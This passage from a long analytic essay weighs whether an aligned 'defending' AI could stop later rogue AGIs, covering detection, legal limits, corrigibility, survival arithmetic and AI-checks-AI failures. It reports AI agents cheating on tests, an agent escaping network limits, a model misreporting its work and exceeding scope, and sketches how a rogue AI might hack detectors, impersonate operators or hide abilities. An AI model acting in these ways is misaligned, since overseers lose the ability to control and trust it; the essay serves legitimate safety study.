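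The study covers only faults that people already know how to measure. An agent needs a test to improve against, and Chen and colleagues list new and rare faults among the ways this kind of research could fail. An AGI that behaved well until it was sure of winning would have such a fault. Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days. Experiments on these would be slow, so alignment research could fall behind research on making AI more capable.

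Some agents also cheated. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents did not try hard to hide their cheating.

Anthropic has released the software for other developers to use on their own models, much as the first laboratory would help the other five, but on a smaller scale. A careless builder can ignore the software, and a partly effective method may do harm even when builders use it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for society. Suppose the fifth laboratory would never release an AGI with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but would release one with a 2 per cent chance, because it would keep the profits while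 the whole world shared the risk. A method that cut the risk from 20 to 2 per cent would then raise the danger to everyone else from zero to 2 per cent.

### Leaving less for a rogue AI to take

Christiano uses "free energy", the physics term for energy available to do work, to mean whatever an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. He doesn't list examples, but unpatched software, idle computers and profitable work that no AI yet does would all qualify. If aligned AIs have already patched the software, rented the computers and taken the work, a rogue system has to compete with those AIs for resources.

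Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, recommends a similar policy that he calls "defensive deployment". Careful developers would release a powerful system only once they were confident it was safe, but would then release it urgently and widely. With many AIs already finding and fixing security flaws, an equally capable rogue AI would find fewer to exploit. It would also struggle to earn money and win allies, because it would be competing with AIs that people trusted more. Income from deployment would help the careful developers stay ahead. Karnofsky admits that a developer deciding when to release is likely to be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than everyone else's.

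Suppose that a rogue AI starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's computing power and doubles its share every month. After a year it would have about 41 per cent. If competition slowed the doubling time to four months, it would have less than a tenth of one per cent after a year, and the defenders would have far longer to notice it. But it would still be growing, so someone would eventually have to find and stop it.

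The aligned systems would need to be roughly as capable as the rogue, but nobody needs special permission to sell a service or rent a computer. Repairs are a little harder, because an AGI that finds a flaw in a hospital's software may still have to wait for the hospital to install the fix. Crime leaves a larger gap, because a law-abiding AI can't take up opportunities for theft, blackmail and fraud before a rogue does, although it can make some of them less profitable.

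The method fails completely if a rogue AI needs very few resources. Tyre notes that the attack in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story costs only a few hundred dollars in materials. Honest competition could not keep an AGI from getting that much.

### Finding dangerous systems and switching them off

A defender has to recognise a dangerous system before shutting it down. A rogue AI moving between computers might look much like a criminal hacker, a foreign intelligence service or a company testing its own security. Critch's immune system depends on making this distinction quickly and on a huge scale. If a detector checked a billion computers a day and gave a false alarm once in a million checks, it would raise a thousand false alarms every day.

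A false alarm matters more when the response is destructive. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one reader thought a non-nuclear pulse emitter would probably need an explosive warhead, which would make it hard to tell from a missile. He asked what an American system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A defender could choose gentler measures, such as disconnecting a machine until a human had looked at it, but these would give an AI that really was rogue more time to escape.

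Another reader worried that a rogue AI could hack the detector. The detector would have to process a lot of information from unsafe computers in complicated ways, using constantly updated software. A rogue that got inside could suppress the alarm until it had copied itself beyond the defender's reach. The first reader had argued that people can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, with fixed code, specialised hardware and very few connections to the outside world. That design might protect the switch that turns a computer off, but it would be much harder to use for the detector, which has to keep learning to recognise new AIs.

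Christiano's gradual alternative would make rogue AIs easier to detect, though some might still go unnoticed. If aligned AIs had already secured most computers, a rogue AI would have fewer places to hide, and unusual activity would stand out more.

### What the law allows

The people who run a defending AI have to obey the law, and the law does not generally let them break into someone else's computers to stop a danger. What the AI may do therefore depends on the kind of organisation it works for. There are five main possibilities:

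| The AI acts as | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' own systems | Has little right to act on anyone else's computers |
| Police | Intervene against people or systems that break the law | Must wait for an offence, and has no authority abroad |
| Army | Attack foreign targets under the laws of war | Does not normally act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
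| Secret service | Carry out covert operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside ordinary law | Could cause a serious conflict if another state found out |
| Sovereign | Use all the lawful powers of a state, by performing its functions or closely advising its leader | The constitution, and the public's willingness to accept it |

Suppose the first laboratory's AGI concludes that a new system at the fifth laboratory, in another country, is dangerous. If the system's owner agrees to outside help, the law is not much of an obstacle. A company that has lost control of its AI may welcome help from a private security firm.

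But the fifth laboratory's managers may object. They might believe the warning is mistaken, or they might want their AI to take over, either because they think it would govern better than people do or because they expect somebody to take over and would rather it were them. If they want it to take over, the system is intent-aligned, and no improvement in alignment would make it safe for everyone else.

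If the owner of a later AI doesn't consent to its being held back, who may authorise this depends on whether that AI has broken the law. If it has hacked a bank, the police in its country can act against it, assuming that they have a capable enough AI and believe the warning. Police from the first laboratory's country can't pursue it abroad. Their government could ask the other government to cooperate, but if it refused, only the army or the secret service could act, at the risk of war.

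An AGI could also gain a great deal of power without breaking any law, by investing well, selling useful products and persuading people to trust it. The police would then have no grounds to stop it, even if it planned to take over eventually. A legislature could close part of this gap by making it an offence to run an AGI without a licence and regular inspections, so that the police could act before the system did any harm. This would help only in countries that passed such a law.

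A government with enough political support can already close a dangerous AI project with inspectors and a court order. If that support is missing, a defending AGI has no more right to close the project than anyone else. An AGI helps most after a dangerous system has escaped and begun to commit crimes, when the authorities want to stop it but don't know how.

A rogue AI, by contrast, could steal computing power, blackmail officials and copy itself into any country. The defender has some advantages too, such as public trust, legal access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities. The first laboratory could increase these advantages by putting its AGI under government control, which would give the AGI police or military powers. Legislators could also relax the rules for defending AIs, but somebody could misuse any power to enter computers without consent.

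### If nobody acts

The legal obstacles make it quite possible that nobody acts until it is too late. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this would end in disaster even if every AGI obeyed its owner. More and more people would control AGIs able to improve themselves, until one owner ordered an AGI to hide, build factories out of sight, become more intelligent and take over.

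Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better by cooperating. If the game is repeated, players can punish a traitor in the next round. Herd thinks there would be only one round, because the first to attack would probably win. He expects the most ruthless owner to move first, while better people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

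Herd originally doubted that the holders of the first AGI would use a pivotal act to stop later ones. He thought that if AI improved fairly slowly, their system could not melt the world's GPUs, so it would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then watch constantly for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. After discussing his post with readers, Herd added that the danger of waiting seemed so obvious that the first groups would probably try anyway.

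One reader found a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and prevent any new challenger, the holders of the first AGI could do the same earlier, so a pivotal act is not so difficult. If those holders can't, the later attacker can't either. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve for an attack or a pivotal act. He still worried that, because a pivotal act could be very bloody, responsible people might put it off until somebody worse had acted. That fear is plausible, but it still assumes that the attacker has a large advantage over forewarned defenders.

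### Helping states agree on limits

Herd hopes the first people to control an AGI will see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium on building more. They would enforce it with their own AGI and share that AGI's benefits widely to give other governments a reason to accept the moratorium. He thinks a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments could coexist for some time, as nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely.

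An AI could help with such an agreement before it was strong enough to enforce one. It could produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, look for terms that both sides would accept, and search shipping records or electricity use for signs of a secret data centre. Two rival projects might let AIs inspect the work of both and report only breaches of the agreement, which would protect their trade secrets. Governments could require chipmakers to build in a way to check how buyers use AI chips. All of this requires the consent of the states concerned, but not an AGI that could defeat an army.

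China would have little reason to trust an AGI built by an American company to inspect Chinese laboratories, even if the company had solved alignment, because an intent-aligned AGI does what its operators want. Each country might need its own AGI inspector, or both might need to examine a shared one very thoroughly before relying on it.

Enforcement also depends on how expensive a dangerous AGI is to build. Tyre compares it with nuclear weapons, which are hard to defend against but which only about nine states possess. Building them requires scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, so other countries can usually notice an attempt. Tyre thinks the world could also ban a dangerous weapon designed by AI if building it were costly and conspicuous, but would have little hope of banning one that people could build cheaply and quietly. The world would also have little hope of banning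 AGI itself if people could build it on ordinary hardware.

States may restrain one another even without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend a theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to this theory, any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a permanent advantage. Such threats could hold back a reckless builder, but the first laboratory's AGI would be an equally obvious target. Other states would see that it was about to become stronger than they were, and they couldn't be sure its owners would use it only for defence.

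*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that supremacy depends on the gap in capability between countries' AIs, so being first by a week would not in itself be enough. China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. But the gap might grow quickly if the leading country used AI to automate its AI research. Rival states would then have a reason to act while the lead was still small, perhaps before the defending AGI was ready.

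### Who controls the defender

Any AI strong enough to stop every dangerous system could also stop many harmless ones. If a government's AGI can disable any computer it considers a threat, the government could use the same power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Better alignment makes such misuse easier, because the AGI carries out its operators' orders more reliably.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a tradeoff in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that a misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, while an aligned one would give its controllers more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. They also argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle some techniques need not. To reduce that risk, they recommend good governance and technical methods that keep an AI under control even if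 it is not fully aligned.

A second AGI under different control would protect people against misuse of the first, but it would be one more system that could go wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn about wide access, since any one of several people with an AGI could try to subjugate the rest.

How much power must be concentrated depends partly on how the rest of the world develops. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a well-known scenario in which one leading AI acquires almost unlimited economic and destructive power. He objects that the scenario leaves everyone else's economy and defences roughly where they started. If ordinary companies and governments also have better software security and medicine by then, a defender needs less power over them to keep them safe, and an aspiring dictator finds them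 harder to subdue. This supports Christiano's gradual approach, provided the improvements arrive before the first serious attack.

Where a defender does need the power to shut down other people's systems, its owners could divide control of that power. Suppose a government would approve 90 per cent of the shutdowns needed in real emergencies and 10 per cent of abusive ones. If three such governments judged separately and all had to agree, they would block almost every abuse but act in only 73 per cent of real emergencies. If any two of the three were enough, they would act in 97 per cent of emergencies and approve only about 3 per cent of abuses, which is better than a single government on both counts.

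The improvement depends on the governments being independent of one another. Three close allies who all relied on the same AGI for their evidence would tend to make the same mistakes. A defender that had to wait for even two votes might also be too late to stop a fast attack.

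## How well aligned the defending AI must be

Governments still need a defending AI to do what they decide, however many of them share control of it. Suppose the first laboratory has put its AGI under the two-out-of-three vote, with orders to watch the other five laboratories and stop any dangerous system they build. The AGI could miss a dangerous system, recognise one but decline to act, or go further than its orders allow. Worst of all, it could cause the catastrophe itself.

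### Four ways to fail

When a defending AI misses a danger, the cause is usually a lack of skill. An AI that searches honestly for a rogue system and overlooks it is still intent-aligned, so the remedy is better training in detection. The exception is an AI that overlooks a rogue system on purpose. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to handle early AGI, warns that misaligned systems might hide their abilities or sabotage safety work. Operators may not be able to tell from an AI's reports whether it failed to find a rogue system or chose not to.

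A defending AI that sees the danger and does nothing may have different aims from its operators, which intent alignment would rule out. But safety training can also cause inaction. Breaking into a computer to stop a rogue AI looks much like breaking into it to steal, so an AI that has learned to refuse requests from thieves may also refuse when its operators ask it to stop a rogue AI this way.

An AI that overreaches may be trying hard to help. If told to disconnect one server at the fifth laboratory, it might cut off the whole city's electricity to make sure the server goes down. The best protection is for the AI to obey explicit limits. Corrigibility also helps, because it lets the operators stop the AI once they notice the overreach.

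To avoid causing a catastrophe itself, a defending AI must have no aim that it could best achieve by killing or disempowering people, and this must stay true once it has the power to do so. Corrigibility protects people only while they can still enforce a shutdown. Good motives aren't quite enough, since a well-meaning defender could start a nuclear war by mistake.

In the survival formula, missed dangers and inaction both lower s, the share of misaligned systems that defenders stop. A defender that notices 95 per cent of dangerous systems and acts against 95 per cent of those will stop at most about 90 per cent. The formula also needs a new term, g, for the probability that the defender itself causes a catastrophe. It leaves out overreach that doesn't lead to a catastrophe, although such overreach would matter a great deal to the people in the dark city.

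Reducing one of these failures often makes another more likely. If the operators tell the AGI to act on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer rogues but shut down more innocent systems. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* points out that a monitor can use a low threshold for raising a flag, because a false flag wastes only the effort of investigating it. A defender could therefore partly avoid the tradeoff by reporting suspicions freely but requiring strong evidence before it acted, at least when there was time to investigate.

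### Three standards for "aligned enough"

Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic writer, sets the lowest standard. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require proof of safety, an exact match with human values or good answers to moral dilemmas. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance of survivors. He also thinks anyone who managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5 per cent with slightly more effort, but he doesn't explain why.

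This standard suits an AGI that performs one large task. A defending AI that operates for years has many more chances to go wrong, and Yudkowsky himself compares a working AGI of this kind to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain it. Barak's example of a very reliable system is commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Suppose a defender decided a thousand times a day whether to act, and made a catastrophic error about once in 16 million decisions. Over ten years it would make 3.65 million decisions, with about a 20 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic error.

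Barak wants AI systems to show "robust reasonable compliance". Compliance means following a detailed specification written by people, even where the AI thinks it could do more good by ignoring it. Compliance is reasonable if the AI follows the spirit of the text where the specification is unclear, as a jury of ordinary people would understand it. Barak gives the example of the logician Kurt Gödel, who claimed to have found a contradiction in the American constitution that would permit a dictatorship. An AI should be able to notice such a loophole but should not exploit it. Compliance is robust if it holds even when an adversary supplies part of the AI's input. A defending AI would badly need this robustness, because a rogue AI might send it messages that seemed to come from its operators.

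Barak would like developers to be able to achieve as much reliability as high-stakes uses need by putting more resources into safety. He says nobody yet knows how to do this.

Barak's standard deals with overreach better than Yudkowsky's, but it leaves people to choose the specification. He accepts that somebody could write a specification that tells an AI to do as much harm as possible. He relies on aligned systems with more resources to contain such an AI, but they could not do so if it were the defender and the strongest AI in the world.

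Other researchers propose that a defence system learn human values and act on them, so that safety does not depend on people correcting it. Such a system would refuse a dictator's orders and could deal sensibly with an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But it would have to learn the right values before it gained the power to impose them, and if it learned them slightly wrong, it would defend the errors as firmly as the correct values. Barak does not want an AI to reason its way to the conclusion that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for humanity. A defending AI would be better placed than any other system to set up such a dictatorship.

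### Waiting for orders

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If a corrigible defender's operators took two and a half hours to approve each action, it could not stop an attack that finished within an hour.

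People can also give the wrong answer. The governments in the two-out-of-three vote might dismiss a correct warning because it was embarrassing or because the evidence was too technical for them to follow. A perfectly corrigible AGI would accept their decision and not act to prevent the catastrophe.

An autonomous defender would act at once and could override its operators, but they would be unable to stop it if it were wrong. Suppose it mistakes a hospital's diagnostic AI for a rogue AI, and its operators order it to stop. If the defender trusts its own judgement above theirs, it may conclude that the rogue AI has deceived them and take the order as further evidence that it is right.

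An intelligent enemy could exploit the defending AGI's corrigibility. If the AGI shuts down whenever its operators tell it to, a rogue AI's best move may be to impersonate them. The AGI therefore has to check who is giving the order, but if it is too suspicious, it is no longer corrigible in practice. This is why the word "robust" matters in Barak's standard.

Barak chooses compliance, though he writes that it rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It also rules out an AI version of the abolitionist John Brown, because a system that takes its idea of reasonable conduct from typical people will share their moral blind spots. Barak would let AIs follow the rules and leave humans to write, change or break them.

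Petrov's case is a better argument for compliance than it first appears, because the machine gave the false warning and a human doubted it. A corrigible defender gives a human the chance to catch its false alarms as Petrov did, whereas an autonomous one has to detect them itself.

Much of the delay comes from asking for permission during the emergency. The operators could approve gentler measures, such as disconnecting a suspect computer, beforehand and require a human order only before the AGI destroyed anything. The AGI would then be slow only where a mistake would be hard to reverse. If gentler measures couldn't contain a rogue AI, somebody would still have to decide whether the defending AGI should wait for permission.

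Operators who begin with a corrigible defender can give it more freedom as they come to trust it, but if they begin with an autonomous one and regret it, they will need its consent to make it corrigible.

### When a risky defender is worth having

No standard will bring g down to zero, so it helps to know how much risk from the defender would be worth accepting. Without a defender, humanity survives N later systems with probability (1 − m)^N, where m is each system's chance of being misaligned. With one, humanity has to survive the defender as well as any later system that gets past it. The defender therefore improves the odds only if

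(1 − g) × (1 − m(1 − s))^N > (1 − m)^N

The table gives results for ten later systems with independent risks and a defender that stops nine in ten misaligned ones. The inputs are again illustrative.

| Chance that a later system is misaligned (m) | Survival with no defender | Survival with a perfectly safe defender | Highest g worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 9% |
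| 10% | 35% | 90% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 60% | 99.8% |

If each later system has a 10 per cent chance (m) of being misaligned, a defender with a 60 per cent chance of destroying humanity is slightly better than none. If m is 1 per cent, even a defender with a 10 per cent chance of doing so is worse than none. The highest risk worth accepting depends mainly on N × m × s, the number of dangerous systems the defender can expect to stop, and roughly equals that number when it is small. When m is 1 per cent, for instance, the defender can expect to stop 0.09 dangerous systems, so the highest risk worth accepting is about 9 per cent.

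The worse the later systems are, the higher the limit, because people have less to lose. A patient who will probably die anyway may rationally accept an operation that kills six patients in ten, but this doesn't make the operation safe. When g is 61 per cent, humanity has about a 35 per cent chance of survival with or without the defender.

Yudkowsky's standard makes sense only given his view of the later systems. If a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people is treated as a g of 50 per cent, a defender that just met the standard would raise humanity's chance of survival from 35 to 45 per cent when m is 10 per cent, but lower it from 90 to 50 per cent when m is 1 per cent. Even a defender with the 5 per cent risk that he thinks is easy to achieve would lower the chance of survival if later systems had only a one in a thousand chance of being misaligned.

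The number of later systems matters too. Suppose the defender has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. With ten later systems, the defender raises humanity's chance of survival from 35 to 81 per cent, because it adds one risk but reduces ten others. With only one later system, the defender lowers the chance slightly, from 90 to 89 per cent. A defender may also be more dangerous than a later system with the same flaws, since its operators have already given it the power that a rogue system would have to seize.

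The inequality compares the defender only with doing nothing, which is a low standard if anything else might work. If m is 10 per cent, a treaty that cut the number of later systems from ten to five would by itself raise the chance of survival to 59 per cent. To do better than the treaty, a defender facing all ten systems would need a g below about 35 per cent, whereas a g below about 61 per cent is enough to do better than nothing.

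The same arithmetic can help to decide between a corrigible defender and an autonomous one. Because of human delays and mistakes, a corrigible defender might stop only 60 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 90, and have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. With ten later systems and m at 10 per cent, humanity's chance of survival would then be 65 per cent. An autonomous defender that stops 90 per cent would be better if its own risk of causing a catastrophe were below about 28 per cent. If m is 1 per cent, its risk would have to be below about 5 per cent. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest in a very dangerous world, where survival depends more on stopping every attack.

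People should be least confident in the defender when the world is very dangerous, because a flaw in the usual training methods would raise g along with m. The laboratory with the first AGI might also misjudge both numbers in its own favour. It might believe that its rivals' systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned and that its own AGI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. It would then expect its AGI to raise humanity's chance of survival from 35 to 86 per cent. If the true figures were 1 per cent for each rival system and 20 per cent for its own, its AGI would instead reduce that chance from 90 to 79 per cent.

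### Catching a misaligned defender before it matters

The calculation is useful only to someone who can estimate g. Anthropic's essay proposes a way to keep g low without first understanding why alignment works. Developers train a model and examine it in many ways, for example by studying its internal workings and by trying to provoke it into bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The essay argues that although none of these methods is reliable enough alone, half a dozen good ones together should catch any dangerous early AGI.

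A model that passes the tests could still be misaligned, and the risk depends heavily on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the tests catch 90 per cent of misaligned models and never reject a good one, and that the developers retrain until a model passes. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the one that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being misaligned. That chance rises to 47 per cent if nine attempts in ten produce a misaligned model, and to 91 per cent if ninety-nine in a hundred do. The developers would get some indication of how often training goes wrong from the number of attempts they needed, which would average about two if half of all models were misaligned and about nine if ninety-nine in a hundred were.

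Even this assumes that the tests stay equally good. Each time developers change the training in response to a failed test, the next model becomes a little more likely to pass for the wrong reason. The essay suggests that developers with an excellent set of tests might do this thousands of times without much harm, but that with two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could produce a dangerous model that passes them all.

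Researchers who know every test can check how good the tests are by deliberately training a misaligned model to pass them. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### What developers found in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company's main alignment test is an automated audit, which puts a model through simulated situations and scores its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best scores so far. It was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. It also resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor, Opus 5, which matters for a defender whose enemies would try to give it false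 instructions. Anthropic had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the tests still had limits.

The audit of Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model passed them all. If a model did, and the scenarios were independent and typical of real use, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 670 situations. A defender that made a thousand decisions a day could still fail daily without exceeding that rate.

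Opus 5.5's willingness to do security work is harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes tests run without some of the protections the company adds for customers. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with harmless security tasks and with tasks that could serve either defence or attack, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A defending AI with these tendencies would be less likely to refuse a legitimate order but more likely to carry out a criminal one.

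The same document rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" a few weeks earlier, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models would behave. The rating went up even though the next model did better in the audit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning behind the rating. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The supporting claims are more modest. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify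 a strong conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

The report also claims that the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities". This is reassuring about current models, but it could not be part of the case for a defending AGI, because a system able to outwit a hidden rogue AI would probably be good at hiding too.

Outsiders had limited means of checking the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

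OpenAI's results that month were worse. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating with users about its work.

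Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. A defending AI would need the same balance between inaction and overreach, with much more at stake. The inaccurate accounts may be the more serious fault in a defender, because corrigibility is of little use if the operators don't know what to correct.

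GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a newer and more capable model can be less well aligned than the one before it. The more hopeful survival calculations depend on risk declining from one system to the next, which isn't automatic even within one company. However, OpenAI found the problem in testing and acted on it at some commercial cost. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. But a laboratory could use a defending AGI without releasing it, so a standard for release would not be enough.

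### What tests can show about a stronger system

A failed test is good evidence, since there is little reason to expect a model that exceeds its authority in a simulation to show restraint when it has more power. Barak assumes that future AGIs will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, so he doubts that a safety method will work on them if it shows no sign of working now. Tests also let developers compare two versions of a model and look for the training change that made one worse, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

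Passing a test is weaker evidence, partly because the result depends on who designs the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that it did release, was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in a few, and those few could matter more for a defending AI with access to other people's computers.

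A model may also behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists this as a weakness of its own argument, along with the possibilities that dangerous abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow and that some kinds of misalignment appear only in particular circumstances. A defending AGI would have a real opportunity to take over, a circumstance that no test can fully reproduce.

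Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only at a dangerous level of ability. His main example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He argues that if this problem first appears at a typical point, about half of all the problems of superintelligence will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. He more or less says that the figure of one half is a guess made in ignorance. The order in which problems appear still matters, and GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence about it. An AI that misreports its work is not necessarily plotting anything, but a mild form of deception has appeared while people can still study it and refuse to release the model. Yudkowsky would reply that a method that cures the mild form may fail against the serious one.

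Anthropic's essay sets a similar limit. It applies its approach to early AGI with roughly the abilities of a human expert, and expects the approach to start failing with systems that reason much better than people. Existing training methods might no longer align such systems, which might also get past the tests in ways no human had imagined. The essay proposes having the tested, human-level AGIs do much of the research needed to align their successors.

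The first laboratory could therefore have reasonable grounds to trust an AGI about as capable as its own staff. The tests may be good enough if such an AGI can hold back the other five laboratories' systems. But if holding them back takes a far more capable system, the laboratory will have to rely on the AGI it has tested to align a defender it cannot test nearly as well.

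## Whether AI systems would fail together instead of checking one another

A laboratory that has its tested AGI align a stronger successor is relying on one AI to protect people from another. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such plans have almost no chance of working. His essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) takes its title from a comic piece by James Mickens, who compared software that corrects hardware faults to a Godzilla hired to keep Mega-Godzilla out of Tokyo. Wentworth applies the comparison to proposals to have one AI oversee another, two AIs debate each other, or a partly aligned AI help design the next one.

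Researchers had already listed ways these plans could fail. One AI might become much stronger than the other, the two might reach an agreement, or their contest might settle into an outcome bad for humans. Wentworth worries that such lists make people think a plan is safe once it deals with every item. He expects something unlisted to go wrong, and thinks nobody could then fix it. People use an AI overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so they can't see what the overseer has missed either. Similarly, if people had a better test for misalignment in a new AI, they would already have used it on the AI that built it.

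### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Several readers replied that Mickens was joking and engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Drives fail constantly in a large data centre, but the data survives because software stores it redundantly. Many processors have a "watchdog", a second processor that restarts the main one if it stops responding. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose one AI produces a dangerous plan once in a hundred attempts, and a second overlooks one dangerous plan in ten. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous plan gets through once in a thousand attempts.

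One reader suggested letting the overseer decide only whether to switch the other AI off, with a machine carrying out the decision. An overseer with no other powers could not go on a rampage itself. If it missed a danger, people would be no worse off than without it, and if it caught one, they could study what had gone wrong. The reader also warned that developers might take more risks because they trusted the overseer, and that retraining an AI after each shutdown might teach it to avoid detection.

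A stop signal works best inside one laboratory, because a laboratory can't build a switch into another laboratory's AGI without permission. It could also do great harm if it controlled the defending AGI, because a misaligned overseer could switch that AGI off just before an attack.

Another reader argued that weaker parties usually do better when stronger ones compete for their favour. Customers get better products from rival companies than from a monopoly, and ruthless politicians treat people better when they could lose an election. He added that using AIs to check each other does not require more AI in total. People could divide the same computing power between two different systems instead of giving it all to one, and support whichever was more helpful.

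Wentworth answered that humans would barely matter in a contest between AGIs. AGIs could copy themselves easily, so he expects them to stop needing human support fairly soon. A third reader thought competition could also lead the strong to exploit the weak more ruthlessly, depending on whether the weak could choose between them. People would have that choice while they controlled the chips and electricity that AGIs needed. The argument from competition is therefore more convincing for the first laboratory's early systems than for much stronger ones later.

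Wentworth concedes that he would be much more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if people understood AI as well as they understand the storage and transmission of information. He thinks good tools for reading an AI's internal workings might make such a plan viable, but that the tools would then provide nearly all the safety and the second AI very little. He underrates the problem of volume, since people may understand how to check an AI's work and still have far too much of it to read.

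### What a shared flaw costs

One reader accepted the engineering examples but pointed out that engineers usually assume their parts fail at random and mostly independently. Even drives don't quite fit this assumption, because those from the same batch tend to fail together, and rebuilding lost data strains the ones that remain. Separate teams can write the same program from scratch to avoid sharing bugs, but this doesn't help if they all follow the same mistaken specification. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

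Suppose three AI checkers examine every later system, each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, and one alarm is enough to stop a system. If the misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of dangerous systems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a kind of deception none of them has learned to recognise. Two per cent of dangers then get past all three for that reason alone. Each checker independently misses another 8 per cent, but all three miss the same danger this way in only about 0.05 per cent of cases. Altogether, about 2 per cent of dangers get past all three, roughly twenty times as many as if all their misses were independent.

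More generally, if each of n checkers misses a share q of dangers, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the share that gets past all of them is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Adding checkers reduces only the second term. The table shows the effect when q is 10 per cent. The last column is for the hundred later systems that each have a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, assuming defenders stop every danger that any checker spots.

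| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Dangers missed by three checkers | Dangers missed by ten checkers | Humanity's chance of survival with three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Almost none | 99% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94% |
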